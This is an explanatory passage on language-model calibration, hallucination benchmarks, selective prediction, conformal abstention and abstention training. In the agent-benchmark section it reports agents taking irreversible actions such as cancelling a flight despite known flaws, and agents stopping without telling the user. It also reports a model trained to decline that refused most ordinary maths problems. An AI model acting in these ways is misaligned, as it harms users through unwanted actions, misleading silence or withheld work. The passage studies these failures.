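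The damage may be fairly easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that a post-trained model looked badly calibrated until they adjusted its temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. At 2.5, the value they used, a 99% probability becomes 86% when there are two options. The adjustment doesn't change which option is more probable, and if every question has two options, it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. It therefore improves calibration but not AUROC. It also doesn't affect percentages that the model writes out in its reply.

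### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known figures on how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected the questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Each model gives an answer and a percentage for its confidence, and the organisers calculate the RMS calibration error. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the first models tested were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points.

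By August 2025, the leaderboard had 33 results, and 28 of them still had calibration errors of 70 or more. The lowest error was 34, from a model that got 20% of the questions right. The most accurate model got 25.3% right, with an error of 50. The University of Sydney (2026) gives the same accuracy for GPT-5. RMS calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so GPT-5's average confidence was at most about 75%. A model with 5.4% accuracy had an error of 89, which is only possible if it was close to certain of nearly all its answers.

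These figures exaggerate the problem, at least for the earliest models, because the organisers accepted a question with an exact answer only if several leading models got it wrong. A perfectly calibrated model might answer 1,000 candidate questions at 80% confidence and get 800 right. If the organisers kept only the 200 it missed, the same model would have 80% confidence and zero accuracy on the resulting test, a calibration error of 80 points.

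The real selection was less extreme, since it involved several models and human reviewers, and it should matter less for later models. Some of the improvement from 80 to 50 may therefore have come about because newer models played no part in the filtering. Even so, the questions are recognisably hard, so a model could lower its confidence on an obscure problem in graduate mathematics, but most 2025 models hardly did. All of these results predate the strongest models of late 2026.

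### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

A more current benchmark looks at whether models decline when they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law, business and software. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the test. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the numbers of each are *c*, *p*, *i* and *a*, then

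$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, the same as a penalty of 1 in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. The hallucination rate leaves out every correct answer, so it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that were wrong. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. So 57 − 20 = 37% of all its answers were wrong, and the remaining 6% were declined or partly correct. Its hallucination rate was therefore 37/(37 + 6), or 86%, even though more than half of its answers were right. That rate is still unflattering, because when GPT-5.5 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about six times out of seven, despite the instruction to admit ignorance.

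*Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), a blog post, gives the same 86% for GPT-5.5 and compares it with 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model, under the tagline that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much. That is true if we count only the questions each model failed to answer correctly. It would be true of all questions only if the two models had the same accuracy, and GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the spring leaderboard. If GLM-5.2 got 40% right, for example, its wrong answers would be 28% of the other 60%, or about 17% of the total. GPT-5.5 would then have given a little over twice as many wrong answers.

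Here are GPT-5.5 and four other models in full. Some of the entries come from arithmetic on published figures, which are themselves rounded.

| Model and date of results | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
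| Claude Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, autumn 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

The autumn results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than it looks. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score above zero.

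Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave between four and five times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon 59. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, Fable 5.1 scores about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for a pub quiz, and Gemini 4 Carbon for questions about drug doses, assuming the pattern holds for those questions.

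A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 50 questions at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. It gets 75 right and 25 wrong, for a net score of 50. Because it declined nothing, every miss was a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate is 100%. Declining the less certain half would have cut that rate to 9%, but it would also have lowered the net score, the benchmark's main measure, to 40. The benchmark can't show whether GPT-5.5 was overconfident because it doesn't collect the model's confidence in each answer.

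A low hallucination rate is just as ambiguous. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page lists MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%, on a leaderboard from shortly before the October revision. Judging by its name, the model has about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its low rate can hardly be due to broad knowledge. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the net score, since such a program would have come fourth out of their 36 models. However, every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

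A model that is more willing to answer can give more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Anthropic found this with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. It declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was slightly lower, but within the margin of error, so the two increases were roughly equal.

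Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, or 57 on the usual scale, whereas Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 only 46. Anthropic used the public part of the benchmark, a tenth of the original questions. With about 600 questions, chance could move the score by roughly 6 points either way, too little to explain the 11-point gap. The public and private questions don't differ much in difficulty either, since Artificial Analysis found an average difference of 0.2 points across 86 models. Fable's safeguards, which pass some questions to weaker models, may account for part of the gap.

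Developers' own hallucination rates are harder still to compare. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, and about three hours later the figure was 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same edit. OpenAI described the changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of the available models' performance. Whatever the reason, nobody should set that 2% beside Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% without checking that both tests used similar questions and the same denominator. For GPT-5.5, the choice of denominator alone makes the difference between 37% and 86%. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44, one point above Fable 5.1. (Both models have since had successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and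 Claude Fable 5.2.)

### Calibration in medicine, law and other specialties

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) tested models on questions from the American medical licensing exams. Where GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5, from the same company, was right only 55% of the time at a similar level of confidence. GPT-4's result shows that post-training doesn't always ruin calibration. But exam questions include all the relevant findings, and a model may be just as sure of its answer when a patient leaves some out.

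Legal results are less encouraging. In early tests of general-purpose models, Dahl and colleagues found that the models tended to be overconfident about case law, and that calibration was worse on complex tasks and on questions about lower courts. Most litigants appear in lower courts, so an average across all courts would understate the risk to a typical litigant.

Average calibration can hide large errors within individual subjects. Suppose a model answers 1,000 health questions, all at 90% confidence, and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but its accuracy could still be well below 90% in some subjects and above 90% in others.

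| Subject | Questions | Confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common adult complaints | 950 | 90% | 874 | 92% |
| Children's doses | 50 | 90% | 26 | 52% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

The model is underconfident by 2 points about adults and overconfident by 38 points about children's doses. Averaging the sizes of these gaps also hides the problem, because the weighted average is only 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 38 = 3.8 points. The 38-point gap is obvious only to someone who looks at the children's doses separately.

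If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, acting on an answer is worthwhile when *p* is above 80%. All 1,000 answers appear to pass, because the model is 90% sure of each one. Acting on the adult answers gains an average of 0.6 units each (0.92 − 0.08 × 4), but acting on the children's doses loses 1.4 units each (0.52 − 0.48 × 4). The overall average is still a gain of 0.5 units, so a developer who looked only at the total would think the model was working well, even if nurses on a children's ward were getting wrong answers about half the time.

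AA-Omniscience shows that reliability varies between fields, although it measures net scores, not calibration. In the November 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by how well it does in the field they need.

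Testing a model on a narrow field takes more questions than most benchmarks have. One benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, or about 143 per topic if they are spread evenly. If a model gets around 60% of a topic's questions right, chance can move its measured accuracy by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The public part of the benchmark has only about 14 questions per topic, so the margin is about 26 points. Jackson and colleagues warn against using this part to compare fields. Measuring calibration takes even more questions than measuring accuracy, because each topic's questions have to be divided again into confidence bins.

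## Selective prediction: answering only above a confidence threshold

The simplest use of a confidence score is selective prediction, in which a system gives an answer only if the answer's score passes a threshold. The method doesn't change the model, so it works even on a model that somebody else trained, provided there is some way to get a score.

C. K. Chow set out the theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for programs that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Chow gave the program a "reject option", which lets it decline to classify an item. In the version based on penalties, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces back to Chow, a wrong classification has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a smaller penalty *d*, and the aim is the lowest average penalty. The program should then answer only when its probability of being right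 is greater than 1 − *d*. This is the earlier condition *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*), with *d* equal to *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Chow's rule needs the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer the best one when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of item. The rule also requires numerical penalties for errors and rejections. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubted that setting these is always possible, since it is hard to quantify the harm when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. In their method, the user picks an acceptable error rate instead, and an algorithm looks for the threshold that meets it.

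They describe the result with two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those. If the system answers *A* of *N* questions and gets *W* of them wrong, then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{A}{N},\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{W}{A}.$$

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee with 99.9% probability an error rate of 2% on the images the network answered (selective risk), while it answered almost 60% of them (coverage). They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. The confidence score only has to rank answers well, so it needs discrimination but not calibration.

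### Raising the threshold on 1,000 medical questions

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 medical questions right, and its operator raises the threshold in three steps.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 85% | 93 | 10.9% | 43 |
| 85% | 65% | 33 | 5.1% | 183 |
| 95% | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 408 |

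Each step removes more right answers per wrong answer than the last. The first removes 107 wrong answers and 43 right ones, the second removes 60 wrong and 140 right, and the third removes 25 wrong and 225 right, or nine right answers for every error avoided. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the second step is worth taking (60 × 4 = 240 > 140) but the third is not (25 × 4 = 100 < 225). If it does twenty times as much harm, the third step is worth taking too.

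The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. For this model it is about 5.8%, assuming that answers between two thresholds are in random order. A useless confidence score would give 20%, because any selection of answers would be 20% wrong. A perfect confidence score would rank all 800 right answers ahead of the 200 wrong ones and give 2.1%. The area can't reach zero because full coverage includes the wrong answers. It also averages over thresholds that nobody would use in medicine, so a system that is better only at high coverage can have the smaller area.

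### Comparing two systems

One system can be more accurate than another only because its confidence threshold is stricter. Suppose system A answers 50 of 1,000 questions with 99% accuracy, and system B answers 800 with 90% accuracy. If A's operator lowered its threshold until it also answered 800, its accuracy might fall to 70%, while B might make no errors on its 50 most confident answers. B would then be the better system at both levels of coverage.

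A fair comparison therefore has to fix either coverage or selective risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both versions of the problem: minimising selective risk at a given coverage, or maximising coverage at a given selective risk. If two systems' risk-coverage curves cross, the better system depends on how many questions need an answer. In the AA-Omniscience results, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 64%, so their coverage was not equal. The results don't show how Fable would have done with a stricter threshold.

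(A stated penalty for errors also produces a ranking. With a penalty of 1, A scores 49 and B 640. With a penalty of 9, A scores 45 and B zero. But this ranks two settings, and B's operator could respond to the higher penalty by raising the threshold.)

### Thresholds with a guarantee

To keep errors below 5% on new questions, an operator might pick the lowest threshold that kept errors below 5% on a set of marked questions. That threshold may have met the limit by luck, especially if the set is small. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this method with ten marked questions and a 5% limit, in which the system gave wrong answers to 7.9% of new questions.

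Conformal methods add a margin to allow for chance. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues were among the first to use them to decide when a language model should abstain. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Set aside *n* questions with known answers.
2. Have the model answer each question, and score the answer. In one version, Google's Gemini Pro gave its most probable answer and then ten more at random, and the score was the number of those ten that the same model judged to agree with the first.
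3. For each possible threshold, count the errors, meaning the questions on which the score passes and the answer is wrong. A withheld answer is never an error.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{errors}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where α is the limit.

The added 1 counts the next question as an error. With 99 held-out questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through up to four errors, because (4 + 1)/100 is exactly 5%. With 15 questions, even a threshold that lets through no errors fails, because 1/16 is more than 5%, so the system has to decline everything. Consistent with this arithmetic, the system in the experiments declined every question at a 5% limit when it had 10 or 15 held-out questions, and began to answer when it had 20.

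The guarantee is that the next question gets a wrong answer with probability at most α. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question was equally likely to appear at any position among the *n* held-out ones. The chosen threshold is at least as strict as the one the operator would have chosen if they had known the answers to all *n* + 1 questions. At that second threshold, the model answers at most a share α of the *n* + 1 questions wrongly, and the new question is no more likely than any other to be one of them. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is uncalibrated or the model is bad, although a bad model will have to decline most questions.

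Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have gone somewhere, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They compared two measures of confidence, the agreement between the model's answers and the probability it assigned to its first answer. The table shows the averages with their largest held-out sets, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

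| Questions and limit | Score | Wrong, of all questions | Declined | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Agreement | 3.5% | 33% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Probability | 3.8% | 61% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Agreement | 7.1% | 65% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Probability | 6.2% | 54% | 14% |

The error limit held in every row, but it applies to all questions, and declined questions count as successes. On TriviaQA the system stayed well within its 10% limit even though one in five of the answers it gave was wrong. A user who reads "at most 10% errors" will probably think that at most 10% of the answers given are wrong.

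(Agreement here is a finer version of the score, which weights each possible count by its probability. With the plain count out of ten, the system declined all of TriviaQA at the 10% limit. The likely reason is that even unanimous answers were wrong too often. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) addresses the same problem in groups of medical models that confer and vote. Its score also uses the record of how the models came to agree, and it tests unanimous votes against counter-evidence.)

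### Limiting errors among the answers given

Selective risk is harder to control because the four-step method requires a quantity that never increases as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold cannot add errors, but it can increase selective risk by removing correct answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin, 2026) adapts the method and tests it partly on medical exam questions, but its guarantee becomes exact only as the number of held-out questions approaches infinity.

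Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use confidence bounds instead. For each threshold, they count the answers given and the errors among them, and calculate the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with those counts. They then choose the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping this upper bound below the limit. If *n* answers contain no errors, for example, the bound at 95% confidence is

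$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

It takes 59 answers without a single error to certify a limit of 5%, and 299 to certify 1%.

They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. The score was semantic entropy over ten answers. They randomly split each dataset into held-out and test questions 100 times. Here are the results for four of the models on TriviaQA with a 5% limit.

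| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Selective risk | Coverage | Splits with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 |

At nearly the same selective risk, LLaMA-3.1-8B answers more questions than Qwen2.5-14B, although it makes more errors when it has to answer every question. Its confidence score evidently separates right answers from wrong ones better.

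Vicuna-7B got a threshold in only one of 100 splits, and it exceeded the limit in that split. Vicuna-13B had a similar result on CommonsenseQA, where it got a threshold in 14 splits and averaged a selective risk of 5.5%. These results don't contradict the theorem, under which "no valid threshold" counts as a success. But an operator who has a threshold is in one of the splits that produced one, and if valid thresholds are rare for that model, this one may well have been found by chance.

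The theorem also requires a stricter bound when the operator tries many thresholds. Dong and Shinnou left that correction out of their experiments, so their good results are encouraging, but the proof doesn't strictly cover them. For TriviaQA, they counted an answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, and any guarantee of this kind depends on how accurately the answers to the held-out questions are marked.

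### A score from self-questioning

In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) gets a confidence score using prompts alone. The model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer the question, rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. Şenol tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, with 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

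At a threshold of 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and accuracy among the answers given rose from 86.9% to 89.7%. All eleven models improved. (Mistral 7B, a small model, did as well as GPT-5.5 when both had to answer everything, at about 89%, so some of the remaining errors may lie in the answer key.)

Along with this improvement, the models withheld many correct answers. The average model declined about 100 questions, 69% of which it had answered correctly when it could not decline. Declining at random would have been worse, since about 87% of the withheld answers would have been right. Still, the models lost roughly two right answers for each error they avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

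The threshold also gives poor control over coverage and error rate. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because the models' ratings clustered together. At a threshold of 0.9, about 10% of the answers given on TruthfulQA were wrong, compared with 33% on 300 ordinary factual questions from another set, which were put to five of the models. The second set required free-text answers and different marking, which may account for part of the gap.

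### When new questions differ from the held-out ones

Conformal guarantees avoid that arbitrariness only while new questions resemble the held-out ones. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early and small language model, on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on an even mix of Wikipedia questions and questions from another source. No single threshold suited both kinds, because when the model gave its answer a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on the Wikipedia questions and 45% of the time on the others.

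The system could answer 48% of the questions in the mix while keeping 80% accuracy. Kamath and colleagues then trained a second program to predict the model's errors from its probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They included some unfamiliar questions in the training, from a different source than those in the test, and coverage rose to 56%. A perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. So it helps to include some unfamiliar questions in the held-out set, even if they differ from the ones users will ask.

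Newer models have the same problem. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a checker to estimate whether answers from Qwen3-14B were right, calibrated it on TriviaQA, and released only answers with an estimated probability above 65%. On new TriviaQA questions, 16% of the released answers were wrong. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, 46% were wrong. The checker released far fewer answers on NQ-Open (15%, compared with about 41%), so it detected some of the difference between the two sets, but too little. If wrong answers were penalized to match the threshold, declining every NQ-Open question would have scored better. However, the marking was strict. After a partial review by hand, the NQ-Open results, averaged across thresholds of 65% and 85%, were close to break-even.

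Selective prediction has a weakness as a remedy for competence gaps because developers can test a confidence threshold only on the kinds of question they have thought of, and a model is most likely to be unreliable on the kinds they haven't. For example, testing a threshold on thousands of questions about common adult complaints doesn't show that answers above it will be reliable for a rare tropical disease.

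*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a 2019 method that can restore the guarantee by reweighting the held-out questions, if the developer knows how the mix of questions has changed. The method doesn't help when the questions stay the same but the model's behaviour changes, for example under social pressure.

### Averages and harm

Even with representative questions, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all of them. The hypothetical model that got 48% of children's doses wrong was wrong on only 10% of all its questions, so it could answer every question under an 11% limit. A patient can't learn the risk for people like them from that overall limit. A 2021 proof, also cited in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, rules out an exact guarantee for every individual case without assumptions about the data.

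Selective prediction can provide risk guarantees for separate groups of questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets separate thresholds by subject and difficulty. When the mix of questions shifted towards hard ones, risk exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials with a single threshold, but stayed at or near the limit with separate thresholds. The separate thresholds also made the system decline many more questions, and in one comparison coverage fell from 85% to 48%.

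Each group also needs its own held-out questions. By Dong and Shinnou's method, certifying a 5% limit on the error rate at 95% confidence takes at least 59 questions, even if the model gets every one right, so 50 questions about children's doses wouldn't be enough.

The guarantees described so far also count every error equally. A threshold that allows eight wrong answers about vitamins passes the same test as one that allows eight missed brain haemorrhages. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) replaces the count with a measure of how bad each error is, and can limit either the total over the predictions the operator uses or the average per prediction. In a clinical example, the measure is the squared difference between the predicted and actual health outcome. This works well for predicted numbers, but for a chatbot's advice someone would have to quantify the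 harm, a difficulty that led Geifman and El-Yaniv to avoid numerical penalties.

### Learning to defer

Withholding an answer helps most if someone else can give a better one. In learning to defer, a system learns to decide, case by case, whether to answer or to hand over to a human expert. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes it as a prominent way of combining the two. Let *m* be the model's chance of being right about a case, *h* the expert's chance, and *c* the cost of the expert's time, measured on the same scale. Handing over pays if

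$$h-m>c.$$

An ordinary threshold rule uses only *m*. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the expert's time is free. If the model is 70% likely to be right about a blurred scan, the scan goes to a radiologist, who may be right only 60% of the time on such scans. If the model is 90% likely to be right about a clearer scan, the scan stays with the model, though the radiologist would be right 98% of the time. A system with good estimates of *h* would reverse both decisions.

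Estimating *h* requires records of experts' decisions, and experts differ. The system in the 2025 paper learns to profile each expert from a few examples, so it can adjust when a new expert joins.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) is, to its authors' knowledge, the first test of learning to defer on real medical data annotated by people. The system can use the model's prediction, defer to an expert, or defer to an expert and provide guidance from the model. It is meant to reduce the number of cases clinicians must review, since a model that detects nearly every disease but raises many false alarms can add to their work. The drop in diagnostic errors at the Nairobi clinics suggests that providing guidance can be worthwhile.

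Selective prediction depends on the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, which is least reliable on unfamiliar cases. It also requires an available expert to handle the cases the model declines. A hospital can arrange that, but someone typing symptoms into a chatbot at home may have no expert to turn to.

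## Training models to abstain

A confidence threshold filters answers that the model has already produced. Developers can instead train the model itself to reply "I don't know." This removes the need for a separate confidence score when people use the model, but the training also fixes how cautious the model is, which developers have had trouble controlling.

### How models behave without it

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) uses about 35,000 questions from 20 datasets to test whether models abstain when they should. In one example, a user's dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the user asks how much to give her without mentioning her weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which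 the model abstains. The benchmark counts hedges and requests for clarification as abstention, so a stricter definition would lower recall.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training raises accuracy. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models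 detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

A likely cause is that reasoning training rewards correct answers to problems that always have one. In models saved at successive stages of post-training, abstention mostly improved until the stage that rewarded checkable answers, and then fell. The two reasoning models date from early 2025, so the 24% may not hold for current ones. A prompt describing when to abstain also raised recall, with little loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate).

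Medical tests give similar results. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, made four versions of multiple-choice medical questions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without some key clinical details, and one with both changes. Adding the option increased the models' measured uncertainty far more than removing the details did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step prompts helped little. (Part of the increase may be mechanical, because an extra option gives a model one more candidate to be unsure about.)

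Human annotators judged that abstaining was right in 77.55% of the cases with missing details. The model abstained in only 13.16% of those, and 71.43% of its abstentions were appropriate. Abstaining at random would have been appropriate more often, 77.55% of the time, although Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. The percentages fit a sample of just 49 cases, in which the model abstained seven times, five of them appropriately. That is enough to show that the model seldom abstained, but not that its abstentions were well targeted.

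In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from medical exam questions and added an "I abstain" option, with a warning about the clinical consequences, so that every other choice was wrong. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. The exam format may partly explain this, since exam questions normally include a right answer. But giving models an explicit option to abstain is clearly not enough on its own.

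### Agents that should stop

When a model works as an agent, abstaining too late can be as bad as not abstaining at all. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single flaw, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it carries out the sound task and refuses or asks for clarification on the flawed one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

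Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5% of the pairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4% and GPT-4o 33.0%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly and 59.1% of the flawed ones. Being able to do a task did not help models recognise its flawed version, as success on one version in a pair was associated with slightly less success on the other.

In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An apology at that point doesn't restore the seat. Some flaws came to light only during the work, and in 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output and carried on. (Not every flaw involves a competence gap. Some tasks call for restraint because the action is risky, however well the agent could perform it.)

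An agent can also fail to explain why it got stuck. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the runs on flawed tasks, the agent avoided the action in question but neither refused nor asked for clarification. If an agent stops because a file is missing and doesn't say so, the user may think the work is finished, which is as misleading as a confident error.

### Training on "I don't know" labels

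*R-Tuning* (2023) describes an early method of supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. The developer asks the model questions with known answers and notes which it gets wrong. The training examples pair each question with an answer and a statement of whether the model is sure of it. In a variant, the example replies to questions beyond the model's knowledge are refusals, such as "I do not know the answer". Models trained on the refusals declined nearly all unanswerable questions, while models without this training seldom did.

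The labels describe what the model knew before training, but its knowledge can change during training. The model may also learn to decline too broadly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on factual questions with their own version of R-Tuning, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The trained model declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, while the original model got 83.0% right.

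R-Tuning may not be the only cause of that result. Ordinary supervised training on the same factual questions, with no "I don't know" labels, also badly damaged the model's mathematics: it got 16.3% of the problems right and 83.7% wrong. Perhaps it had learned to give short answers without working them out. If so, the R-Tuning model was declining problems it could no longer solve, which is at least better than getting them wrong.

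### Rewarding abstention

TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' method, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model attempts each question several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the average for that question.

If a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0, training can compare each attempt's reward with the average for that question. When one attempt is wrong and another abstains, the average is −0.5, so the abstention scores above it and is reinforced. When one is right and the other abstains, the average is +0.5, so the abstention scores below it and is discouraged. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on those it usually gets right, without anyone labelling the questions beforehand. If abstaining also earned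 −1, it would tie with a wrong answer, and the model would learn nothing from comparing the two. Because the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

The table below shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult. The last column gives selective risk, the share of given answers that were wrong.

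| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

Training with TruthRL instead of rewarding accuracy alone led to about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is a good tradeoff for almost any use. On the hardest questions, which almost none of the methods could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time.

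A bare "I don't know" is a poor reply when the user could supply the missing fact. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained to identify what is missing when it abstains. In one example, the user gives an equation for *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. The model should abstain and point out that *y* is undefined.

On a question without an answer, abstaining earns 0.3, and another 0.7 if a second model judges that the explanation matches a reference explanation. Any attempt at an answer earns nothing. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. (Correct formatting earns a separate point in both cases.) If *u* is the probability that the question has no answer, *s* the chance of solving it if it has one, and *k* the chance of a correct explanation, abstaining pays when

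$$u\,(0.3+0.7k) > (1-u)(1+s).$$

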